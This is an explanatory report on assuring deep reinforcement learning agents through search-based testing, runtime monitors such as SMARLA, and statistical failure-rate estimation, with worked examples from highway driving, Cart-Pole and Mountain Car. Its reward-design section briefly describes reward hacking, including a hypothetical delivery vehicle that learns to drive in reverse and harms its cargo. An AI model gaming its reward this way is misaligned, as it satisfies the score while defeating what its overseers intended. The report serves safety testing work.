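# Assuring deep reinforcement learning agents through testing before deployment and monitoring in operation

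## Deep reinforcement learning agents and how they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network selects the actions, so the agent can work from raw input such as camera images or long lists of sensor readings. Researchers have applied the technique to driving, robotics and healthcare, where a wrong action can injure someone. Training does not guarantee that the agent will avoid such actions, so engineers commonly test it before deployment and run a monitor beside it while it operates.

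### A simulated driver

*Highway* simulates a car driving among other traffic on a multi-lane road. It comes from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source software for reinforcement learning. Zolfagharian (2024) trained an agent on a three-lane version for a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*. The agent receives 15 numbers describing the motion of its own car and of nearby vehicles within a certain range. At each step it can move left, move right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. It loses 10 points for a collision, and gains 0.1 for being in the rightmost lane and up to 0.4 for high speed. The run ends at a collision or after 30 steps.

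Mathematically, the task is a Markov decision process with five components, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability that taking an action in one state leads to another state. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The highway agent's task satisfies this only roughly, since a car just out of range can matter a moment later.

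A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, define it broadly, as a rule that gives each action a probability; Zolfagharian works with deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, written as the sequence of states and actions along the way. The Q-value is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

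$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

Zolfagharian's driver is a deep Q-network. It takes in the 15 numbers and outputs an estimated Q-value for each of the five actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. In the basic form of the algorithm, each training step moves an estimate towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The Q-values estimate only reward. If accelerating scores 12.3 and braking 12.1, the agent accelerates, and the danger of a collision affects this choice only to the extent that the network has learned that collisions reduce reward.

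After 70,000 training steps, the agent drove for an average of 29 of the 30 steps without a collision. But when Zolfagharian sampled 4,000 episodes from different starting states, 222 of them, about one in eighteen, ended in a crash.

### Earning too little and doing harm

Zolfagharian distinguishes two kinds of failure. A reward fault occurs when the total reward of an episode is at or below a chosen threshold, as when the car crawls along an empty road. A safety violation, which the thesis calls a functional fault, occurs when the agent reaches a state that breaks a stated requirement, in this case that the car must not hit another vehicle. People set the requirement separately from the reward function, which may reflect it poorly.

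The highway task shows how far the two can come apart. In the source code that the Farama Foundation publishes, the simulator adds up the reward terms for a step and rescales the sum $x$ to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{x - c}{0.5 - c}$$

Here $c$ is the collision term, $-1$ by default and $-10$ in Zolfagharian's version, and 0.5 is the maximum sum of the speed and lane terms. The speed term rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to its maximum of 0.4 at 30. The table applies this formula, without discounting, to four idealised drives in the right-hand lane, and counts the reward for the collision step as zero, its minimum.

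| Drive | Total reward, collision term −1 | Total reward, collision term −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 30 steps, no collision | 22.0 | 28.9 |
| 30 m/s, collision at step 24 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 30 m/s, collision at step 30 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 30 m/s, 30 steps, no collision | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Under the default setting, a fast drive that ends in a crash at step 24 or later earns more than a slow drive that ends safely. With the tenfold penalty, this is true only if the crash comes on the last step. Rewards are rescaled so that the worst step scores zero whatever the penalty, so a crash loses the agent little beyond the reward from the remaining steps, and near the end of an episode few remain. The larger penalty works indirectly, by reducing the value of speed from 0.27 to 0.04 per step. The best drive is still both fast and safe, but a tester who looked only at total reward could pass a drive that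 ended in a collision and flag a cautious one.

The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, explains that the rescaling avoids negative rewards because an agent that expects only losses may prefer to crash early and end the episode. The developers also deliberately leave a safe following distance out of the reward. They expect the agent to learn it, since the car in front could brake at any time. Whether it does depends on how much sudden braking it meets in training.

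One of Zolfagharian's recorded episodes shows how the reward influences the agent's behavior. The agent moved into the rightmost lane, where it earns more reward, and sped up to overtake. A slower car then appeared ahead in the same lane. By step 12 the agent was closing on it at high speed, and the episode ended in a collision.

Better reward design would help, but published reward functions are often flawed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving and found flaws in nearly all the functions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to driving itself, which has several conflicting goals whose right balance changes with the region, the weather and the type of road. An agent can also satisfy the reward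 function in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, harming its cargo.

### Why these agents are hard to assure

Testers can check most software against a written specification of what it should do. For an agent that drives on a highway, nobody writes down the correct action for every state, because engineers use the learning algorithm to find those actions. Imrie and colleagues conclude that single pairs of state and action are hard to label as safe, and that the analysis has to cover whole sequences. For example, accelerating behind a distant car is harmless, but the same action a few seconds later may not be.

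Optimal behaviour is even harder to judge. *Learning from the Test* (2026) proposes a way to test for both safety failures and poor decisions. It points out that testers have no clear oracle (a dependable procedure for telling right decisions from wrong ones) for identifying poor decisions, and that expert review takes too long to scale. Collisions are easier to detect because the simulator registers them, but the decision that made a collision unavoidable may have come many steps before the impact.

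Errors can also build up over a sequence, because each action changes the state from which the next one starts. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this with Lyapunov exponents. If two runs begin a tiny distance apart, the gap between them after $t$ steps is roughly $e^{\lambda t}$ times its original size, where $\lambda$ is the largest exponent. A positive $\lambda$ means that the runs diverge exponentially. At $\lambda = 0.1$ per step, the gap grows tenfold in 23 steps. The paper tested policies on a standard set of simulated bodies and found positive exponents for every deep reinforcement learning method on the more complex ones, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". These are small control tasks without traffic, so the result does not establish how fast a driving agent's runs would diverge. It does show that passing a test from one starting state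 can be weak evidence that an agent will pass from an almost identical one.

There are also too many states to test them all. If each of the highway agent's 15 inputs took only ten values, there would be $10^{15}$ combinations, and a tester who checked a million every second would need about 32 years. The real inputs are continuous, and the other cars behave partly at random. The sequence of decisions also matters, and five possible actions at each of 30 steps allow about $10^{21}$ sequences. Realistic simulators need a lot of computing time for each run. Recordings from real vehicles take less computing time to replay but rarely contain the unsafe states a tester most wants to see. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds in every state, would avoid sampling, but Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, describe it as computationally expensive and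 NP-complete for neural-network policies. The known exact methods for NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Finally, most agents learn in a simulator, since trial and error with a real car would be dangerous. Imrie and colleagues ask that the simulator reproduce the dynamics of the real world and cover the operating domain, meaning the conditions under which people will use the system. The highway simulator's faster variant, which has three lanes and a 30-second limit, falls short of this because it does not check for collisions between the other cars. An agent trained there never has to deal with a pile-up ahead of it, and a test in the same simulator cannot reveal that the agent is unable to handle one.

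### Testing, monitoring and the claim that joins them

Testing a deep reinforcement learning agent means running it from chosen starting configurations, usually in simulation, and recording which episodes break a requirement. The testing method in *DreamTest* (2026) targets configurations on which the trained agent still fails. Zolfagharian's STARLA searches for episodes that break a requirement instead of relying on random runs to find them. A monitor is a component that observes the agent in operation and raises an alarm when it classifies the situation as unsafe. Zolfagharian's monitor, SMARLA, predicts violations from the agent's Q-values. An alarm can't prevent a violation by itself, so the system also needs a fallback, such as a simpler controller, an emergency stop or a human driver who takes over. An assurance case is a structured argument that the system meets a stated claim, backed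 by evidence from testing, monitoring and the fallback. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

How much a tester or monitor can do depends on access to the agent. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for monitoring. White-box monitoring requires the network's architecture and weights, the reward function and the training data. Grey-box monitoring requires the agent's inputs and outputs and the training data. Black-box monitoring requires only observed inputs and outputs, and their definition of outputs includes Q-values. Zolfagharian's thesis adds data-box testing, in which the tester has the training data but no access to the model's internals.

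Black-box methods are practical because safety engineers often work with an agent that another company built. However, this definition stretches the term by letting methods use Q-values. A supplier may deliver a controller that exposes only the chosen action, and some reinforcement learning agents do not compute Q-values. A method that needs Q-values can therefore count as black-box and still be impossible to use with a given product.

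Zolfagharian argues that no testing method can guarantee to find every safety violation, because real environments are dynamic and present too many possible situations, and that a monitor must therefore watch the agent in operation and predict violations early enough for someone or something to intervene. Zolfagharian concludes that combining search-based testing with runtime monitoring can significantly improve the safety and reliability of these agents. The limits of testing are hard to dispute, but the benefit of the combination is an empirical question, and Zolfagharian evaluated the two methods in separate experiments on small simulated control tasks, without measuring their joint effect. The methods are also not independent. The monitor learns from labelled test episodes, and Zolfagharian acknowledges that it works better when testing has been more comprehensive, and that grouping similar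 states together reduces this dependence but does not remove it. The monitor may therefore also miss kinds of failure that never appeared in testing, and how often that happens determines how much risk it removes.

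## Searching for failures before deployment

The failures found in testing depend on how the tester chooses the runs. The simplest method is to pick starting configurations at random, but a well-trained agent passes almost every run, so the tester learns little. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained agents for four simulated control tasks, kept only those that failed rarely, and ran each from 100,000 random starts. The agents failed 226, 164, 112 and 56 times. At the lowest of these rates, a tester needs about 1,800 runs on average to see one failure. Those runs take about ten seconds in that simulator. *DreamTest* reports that a single run in a more demanding simulator takes tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, 1,800 runs would take 15 hours.

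Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem, in which earlier results, or a model built from them, determine what to test next. The methods differ in what the tester varies (the starting configuration, the actions, or the intermediate states) and in what guides the choice.

### STARLA

STARLA edits whole episodes. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) applied it to two standard tasks in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright for 200 steps. The safety requirement is that the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. A falling pole ends the episode but does not count as a safety violation. In Mountain Car, the agent rocks an underpowered car back and forth until the car can climb out of a valley. The safety requirement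 is that the car does not cross the left-hand border.

The method is a genetic algorithm, a search that scores a population of candidate solutions and combines and alters the better ones over several generations. Here each candidate is an episode, and the tester obtains the initial population of 1,500 by running the agent from random starting states.

STARLA then scores each episode $e$ on three quantities, called fitness functions, and tries to make each of them small:

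$$f_1(e)=\sum_i r_i, \qquad f_2(e)=1-\Pr(\text{violation}\mid e), \qquad f_3(e)=\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_i\Big(\Pr(a_i\mid s_i)-\max_{a\neq a_i}\Pr(a\mid s_i)\Big)$$

The total reward $f_1$ is useful to the extent that reward falls as danger rises. A classifier predicts the violation probability in $f_2$. The third quantity is the average margin by which the agent preferred its chosen action to its second choice. When this margin is small, a slight change of state can lead the agent to choose a different action. The algorithm keeps the best episodes on each measure rather than combining the three into one score. It also archives every episode that passes at least one measure's threshold, such as a predicted violation probability of 95%.

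The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The Cart-Pole data alone contained about 250,000 raw states, too many for the forest to learn from. STARLA therefore groups states together when the agent's Q-value for each action is nearly the same in all of them. It then represents each episode as a row of ones and zeros that records which of these abstract states occurred, but not their order. For Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on the 1,500 random episodes and 611 from the agent's own training, favouring late ones because they resemble the finished agent's behaviour. On episodes not used to train the forest, precision (the share of predicted violations that were real) and recall (the share of real violations that were predicted) both reached 97% for Cart-Pole and 99% for Mountain Car.

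New episodes come mostly from crossover. The algorithm picks a promising episode, cuts it at a random step, finds another episode that passes through the same abstract state, and swaps the parts that follow. Suppose the cart in one Cart-Pole episode drifts to the right with the pole leaning slightly, and the cart in another reaches an equivalent state and then runs off the track. Joining the start of the first episode to the end of the second gives a candidate violation without a simulator run. The result can also be an impossible episode, because two states with equal Q-values are equivalent to the agent but may differ physically.

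Mutation slightly changes the position, speed or pole angle at one step of an episode and runs the agent in the simulator from there. On average, a whole search ran only 128 mutated episodes for Cart-Pole and 139 for Mountain Car.

After at most ten generations, the tester executes the archived episodes to find out which are real. It starts the simulator from the episode's first state and lets the agent act. If the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the tester shows it the recorded state in place of the actual one, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses differently. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this substitution by noting that real sensors are noisy too, and they report that the two states were within a cosine distance of 0.25 in 94% of the Cart-Pole cases and 99% of the Mountain Car cases. This threshold is loose, because cosine distance ignores the lengths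 of the two vectors and 0.25 allows an angle of 41 degrees between them. Some of the confirmed violations may therefore depend on an observation error that happens to make the agent choose the recorded action.

The comparison with random testing gave both methods the same number of executed episodes. One version excluded the 1,500 initial episodes from this total, as if the agent's supplier had provided them. The other included them and counted their violations among those found.

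| Task | Initial episodes | Episodes executed | Violations, STARLA | Violations, random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

These are averages over 20 searches, and all four differences are statistically significant. They are also smaller than the forest's accuracy would suggest. Not counting the initial episodes, only 16% of the Mountain Car episodes that the tester executed were violations, against 13% for random testing. This is probably because the forest was trained on episodes that had actually happened, while crossover produces some episodes that cannot happen. The archive also admits episodes that merely had a low reward or a small action margin.

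These agents were far from well trained for safety. In random testing, they broke the requirement in 33% of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that the standard reward functions do little to discourage these violations, and they expect real agents to commit far fewer. But STARLA would also work less well if failures were rare. At the failure rate of the Cart-Pole agent that Lin and colleagues tested, 1,500 random episodes would contain three or four failures. That is too few to train a random forest, so the tester would have to rely on episodes from the agent's training. A STARLA search also took 89 minutes for Cart-Pole and 65 for Mountain Car, and Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing may be the better choice where simulation takes little compute.

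The violations STARLA finds can also help describe when the agent fails. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate violating episodes from safe ones and used the branches as rules. One Cart-Pole rule predicts a violation if abstract states 12 and 23 occur and abstract state 5 does not. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right-hand border and the pole leans steeply to the right, so the agent can only keep the pole from falling by driving the cart off the track. In state 5, the cart is further in and the pole is more upright, which leaves room to recover. Engineers can retrain the agent on the situations such a rule describes or watch for them in operation.

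On Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.9%, measured on data with equal numbers of violating and safe episodes. These figures imply false alarms on about 1.3% of safe episodes. If only one episode in 500 were a violation, about six in seven episodes that matched a rule would be safe. In addition, the violating episodes came from the search and the safe ones from random runs, so a tree may partly have learned to tell searched episodes from random ones.

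### Starting from danger, or from the beginning

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, vary the actions that lead up to the test and leave the agent out of the search. In their example, the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, a depth-first search tries actions, backs up whenever Mario dies, and continues until it has completed the level. The places where it had to back up are boundary states, where the player can still survive but one action may lead to a state where no policy can survive. Because a game can respond randomly, the search repeats each action. To observe an outcome of probability $p$ with confidence $c$, it needs $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ repetitions, or 22 for a one-in-ten outcome at 90% confidence.

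Each safety test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent, and checks whether it survives the next 40 steps. Other tests hand over control slightly earlier or later, or try every combination of the last few actions. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the basic tests, and one with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. Tappler and colleagues also use fuzzing, mutating and recombining the successful action sequence to reach many different parts of the level. They use the resulting sequences to measure how much reward the agent earns from unfamiliar positions, not to test safety.

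The approach takes little compute. The search took minutes on a laptop, whereas the agents had trained for days on a cluster. But it only works for tasks that a search can solve. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that in a complex environment a solution may be hard to find, and may pass near only some of the dangers. The fail rates also measure only how often the agent fails to escape danger after the test puts it there. An agent that fails 38% of these tests could still be fairly safe if it rarely got into such positions by itself.

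Varying only the starting configuration avoids both this problem and STARLA's substituted observations. The tester chooses the configuration and does not intervene until the episode ends, so the agent reaches every failure by its own actions. Many methods use reward to choose which configurations to test. If the agent earns little from one, they try similar ones. Lin and colleagues show how this approach fails on good agents. In their Cart Pole environment, every successful episode earns exactly 500, so the reward cannot be used to identify which successes were narrow.

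Their alternative, Prior Random Testing, relies on a person's judgement of what makes the task hard. In Cart Pole, a cart that starts far from the centre and moves fast is harder to control, so the tester marks the extremes of each starting value as likely to cause failures. The method spreads tests evenly over the input range but tests the extremes early. It places each new value as far as possible from its nearest earlier value. With tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next goes to 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, rather than to 0.5, which is 0.2 away. Where the hard cases lie in the middle, as with a car that starts at the bottom of a valley without speed, a simple transformation moves the early tests from the extremes to the centre. The method handles one dimension at a time because finding the emptiest spot in many dimensions is computationally intractable.

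Lin and colleagues compared testing methods by counting how many tests each needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. The methods included MDPFuzz, which mutates earlier tests, guided by low reward and unfamiliar states, and G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose tests. The tasks included Lunar Lander, which requires a soft landing on a pad, and Humanoid, which requires a simulated robot to walk without falling.

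| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. On Cart Pole, MDPFuzz did almost five times worse than random testing. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz did best, because low-reward starts surround the failures and lead the search to them. It needed 96 tests there, not counting the 2,000 passing runs it required as preparation. The human tester was also slightly wrong about Mountain Car, having marked a start at −0.5, the valley floor, as hardest, when the failures clustered near −0.3. On Humanoid, whose starting configuration has 47 numbers, Prior Random Testing's lead over two other guided methods was not statistically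 significant.

The hard regions seem to depend more on the task than on the agent. When Lin and colleagues trained agents with different algorithms on the three smaller tasks, blocks of failures appeared where they had predicted for each task. Isolated failures also appeared elsewhere, and only the evenly spread tests could catch those.

### Learning from the training log

Prior Random Testing uses no data about the agent, although developers usually have plenty. Training produces a log of thousands of episodes, each with its starting configuration and outcome. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, trains a small neural network on these pairs to predict from a configuration whether the agent will fail. The network is a surrogate model, a substitute for the simulator that takes less compute to run. INDAGO then starts from failures in the log and searches for configurations with a high predicted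 chance of failure. The tester simulates only the configurations this search finds.

INDAGO's network goes straight from the configuration to the verdict and ignores what happened in between. *DreamTest* uses the rest of the log, which records every observation, action and reward. From these it trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Given a new configuration, the model generates several complete episodes step by step, using a learned copy of the agent to choose the actions. At every step $t$ it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the episode ends there and a failure score $\hat y_t$. The score of one generated episode is

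$$s=\sum_t p_t\,\hat y_t$$

and the configuration's score is the average over the generated episodes. Neither the simulator nor the real agent takes part, and scoring takes about a millisecond per configuration.

The evaluation used three tasks: parking a car among parked vehicles, keeping a humanoid robot upright, and driving DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers from camera images. *DreamTest* compares predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a ranking places failures above passes. A random ranking scores the failure rate, which was 0.014, 0.066 and 0.128 on these tasks. INDAGO's network scored 0.061, 0.149 and 0.235, and the world model scored 0.120, 0.198 and 0.422. Both did much better than chance but are far from reliable at predicting a single outcome.

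This can be enough for a search, because the simulator checks every proposal. With 50 simulator runs and ten models averaged together, the world model led to 14.5 new failures on Parking, 21.5 on Humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar. The best rival combinations found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 respectively, using INDAGO's network on Parking and Humanoid. The difference on Humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one failure on Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on Humanoid.

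Generating the episode matters most when the outcome depends on a long interaction. When the developers kept the trained world model but predicted failure directly from the configuration, the DonkeyCar score on the logged outcomes fell from 0.393 to 0.177, while the Humanoid score barely changed. A humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall, while a bend in the road affects the car only when it gets there. These INDAGO figures all come from the developers of a competing tool, though they gave every surrogate the same data and tuning budget.

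### Stale labels and replayed failures

*DreamTest* identifies two errors in how earlier studies scored such tools. One is that they assumed the outcomes logged during training still held for the final agent. An agent changes throughout training, so a configuration that made it fail early on may not make the finished agent fail. Rerunning logged configurations with the final agent changed 2.0% of outcomes on Parking, 7.9% on Humanoid and 10.0% on DonkeyCar.

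Those percentages understate the problem, because most logged episodes are passes. More than half of the logged failures on these two tasks became passes when someone checked them (71 of 132 on Parking and 439 of 836 on Humanoid). Part of the change is chance, since the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. Humanoid also had 406 passes that became failures, and the developers ran each configuration only once.

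A surrogate that scored well in earlier studies may therefore have been good at predicting how a half-trained agent behaved. The comparisons between tools still seem valid, because the world model had the highest score on each task even after relabelling, but the absolute scores are less reliable. STARLA has a milder form of the same weakness, because 29% of the Cart-Pole episodes used to train its random forest came from the agent's training. Its violation counts do not depend on those labels, because the tester executes every episode before counting it.

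The other error is to credit a search with finding failures that it was given as input. INDAGO's searches begin from failures in the log and can return the same failures, or nearly the same, so a study that counts every failure overstates what the tool discovered. On DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by the world model produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of logged failures and only 3.8 were new. A simpler method, scoring a pool of fresh configurations and running the top 50, produced 12.2 new failures.

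Excluding exact copies can still leave near-duplicates. *DreamTest* counts a failure as new if its configuration, rounded to four decimal places, differs from that of every logged failure, so a road with a very slightly different bend qualifies. To check for near-duplicates, the developers also grouped failures by how the episode unfolded. The genetic search's 3.8 new failures fell into about one group, and the simpler method's 12.2 fell into nearly five.

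Earlier failure counts from seeded searches are therefore upper limits on what the tools discovered, and readers can't correct them without the original configurations. STARLA's 2,367 Cart-Pole violations call for the same caution because they are failing episodes, and the number of different weaknesses behind them could be much smaller. Crossover copies the ends of existing episodes, so if the cart runs off the track in one of those ends, each new beginning attached to it can count as another violation.

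### What a search can establish

A single confirmed failure proves that the agent can break the requirement in that simulator under those conditions, which is enough to refute a claim that it never does. The failure counts against the agent only if some policy could have succeeded, so Lin and colleagues verified that even their hardest starting configurations were solvable. They also fixed the simulator's random seed, so a configuration that fails once fails on every run, though it might pass with another seed. A failure does not show how often the same conditions arise in use, and a fault in the simulator can produce a failure that no real vehicle would suffer.

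A search may find no failures because of how it chooses tests, even when the agent can fail. G-Model was run on a Mountain Car agent known to fail in 56 of 100,000 random starts. In 19 of 20 attempts, it ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure. It tends to propose tests at the edges of the input range, while this agent's failures lie near the middle. A search that finds many failures can also miss others. A method called QD found many Cart Pole failures but missed a cluster in which the cart starts at the far left with almost no speed, and Lin and colleagues judge that more tests would hardly have helped. Random tests support a statistical bound on the failure rate, provided that testers draw them in the proportions that occur in use. A guided search deliberately departs from those proportions, so even a very long series of passes supports no such bound.

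## Estimating how often the agent fails

A failure rate describes an agent in use, so it depends on how often each situation arises there. Software engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. If $Op(x)$ is the probability that an episode starts from configuration $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability that the agent then breaks the safety requirement, the failure probability per episode is

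$$p=\sum_x Op(x)\,f(x)$$

with an integral in place of the sum when $x$ is continuous. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that the same sum for a neural-network classifier equals the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

A search for failures selects inputs at different frequencies from those in $Op(x)$, so the share of its tests that fail is not an estimate of $p$. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore separate debug testing, which looks for as many faults as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates reliability.

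### Passing every test

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent episodes from the operational profile and the agent passes all of them. An agent with failure probability $p$ does this with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes $n$ independent test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, where the 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, rounded up. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or about 46,000 at 99% confidence.

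Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that this kind of 95% confidence means an agent worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This is different from a 95% probability that the agent is good enough. If a company submitted only agents that fail slightly more often than the one-in-10,000 limit, about one in twenty would pass, even though none were good enough.

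After one failure, the tester has to count both ways of doing at least this well, no failures or exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}=0.05$$

The solution is about $4.74/n$, so the same claim now takes 47,400 episodes. Further failures raise the requirement again.

| Failures observed | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |
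| 10 | 169,600 |

The tester must choose a row before starting. A tester who plans 30,000 episodes, sees one failure and continues to 47,400 gives the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes then has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

With more failures, a tester can estimate the rate itself. For the Mountain Car agent that failed in 56 of 100,000 random starts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.2 to 7.3 failures per 10,000. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so 100 failures give a standard error of about 10% of the estimated rate. Collecting that many can take a very large number of runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for a policy controlling the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate,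 100 failures take about 280,000 runs, and 50 trials on a physical robot would have a 98% chance of showing none.

These calculations also assume that episodes are independent. Suppose a tester runs 30,000 episodes on 300 road layouts, 100 on each, and on each layout the agent either always fails or never fails. The tester then has only 300 independent results, and the upper limit is 1% rather than 0.01%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the assumption by treating the probability of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

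### Weighting the dangerous cases

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the rate in use. The tester draws configurations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, and corrects each result by how much more or less often that configuration occurs in use:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

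Here $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose heavy traffic makes up 0.1% of a highway agent's driving, but the tester runs 500 of 1,000 test episodes in it. Each failure in heavy traffic then gets a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. If the agent fails 50 of the heavy-traffic episodes and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is $50\times0.002/1000$, or one in 10,000, although the agent failed 5% of the tests.

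The example also shows the method's weakness. A single failure in light traffic would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 21 in 10,000. Such a failure is still plausible after 500 passes in light traffic, because on their own they only limit the failure rate there to 0.6%. The low estimate is therefore convincing only if there is good reason to believe nearly all failures occur in heavy traffic.

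If the proposal leaves out a region where the agent fails, the estimate is too low and the results don't show the error. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally that the proposal must give some probability to every configuration that can fail. A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the operational profile. With a share of one tenth, no weight can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this safeguard when estimating the error rates of language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to obtain a high-confidence upper bound on the failure probability of a control system.

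### Learning from weaker agents

When the outcome of an episode is partly random, the most efficient proposal is proportional to $Op(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Between two equally common configurations, one that fails 4% of the time should get twice as many tests as one that fails 1% of the time. But the tester doesn't know $f$, and an agent that rarely fails produces few failures from which to estimate it.

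Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this problem at DeepMind by learning from earlier versions of the agent. Half-trained agents fail much more often, and the training log already contains their failures. The researchers trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting configuration, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. They used its predictions for the finished agent as an approximation of $f$.

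The experiments used two simulators. In Driving, the agent steered a racing car, the starting configuration was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In Humanoid, the agent had to keep a simulated body standing from a given pose. To find one failure, the tester drew 1,000 candidate configurations for Driving or 10,000 for Humanoid, ran the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, the tester used importance sampling. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure across five agents, and the number needed to estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

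| Task | Method | Episodes to find a failure | Episodes to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Random testing | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Driving | Learned predictor | 5 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Random testing | 110,000 | 510,000 |
| Humanoid | Learned predictor | 33 | 15,000 |

The median reduction in the testing needed was 198-fold for Driving and 3,100-fold for Humanoid when finding a failure, but only about 14-fold and 34-fold when estimating the failure rate. The reduction is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the rate, while a search can stop at the first failure. The time to find a Humanoid failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against true rates measured with 5 million random episodes for Driving and 20 million for Humanoid. Running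 that many episodes in a realistic simulator would be impractical.

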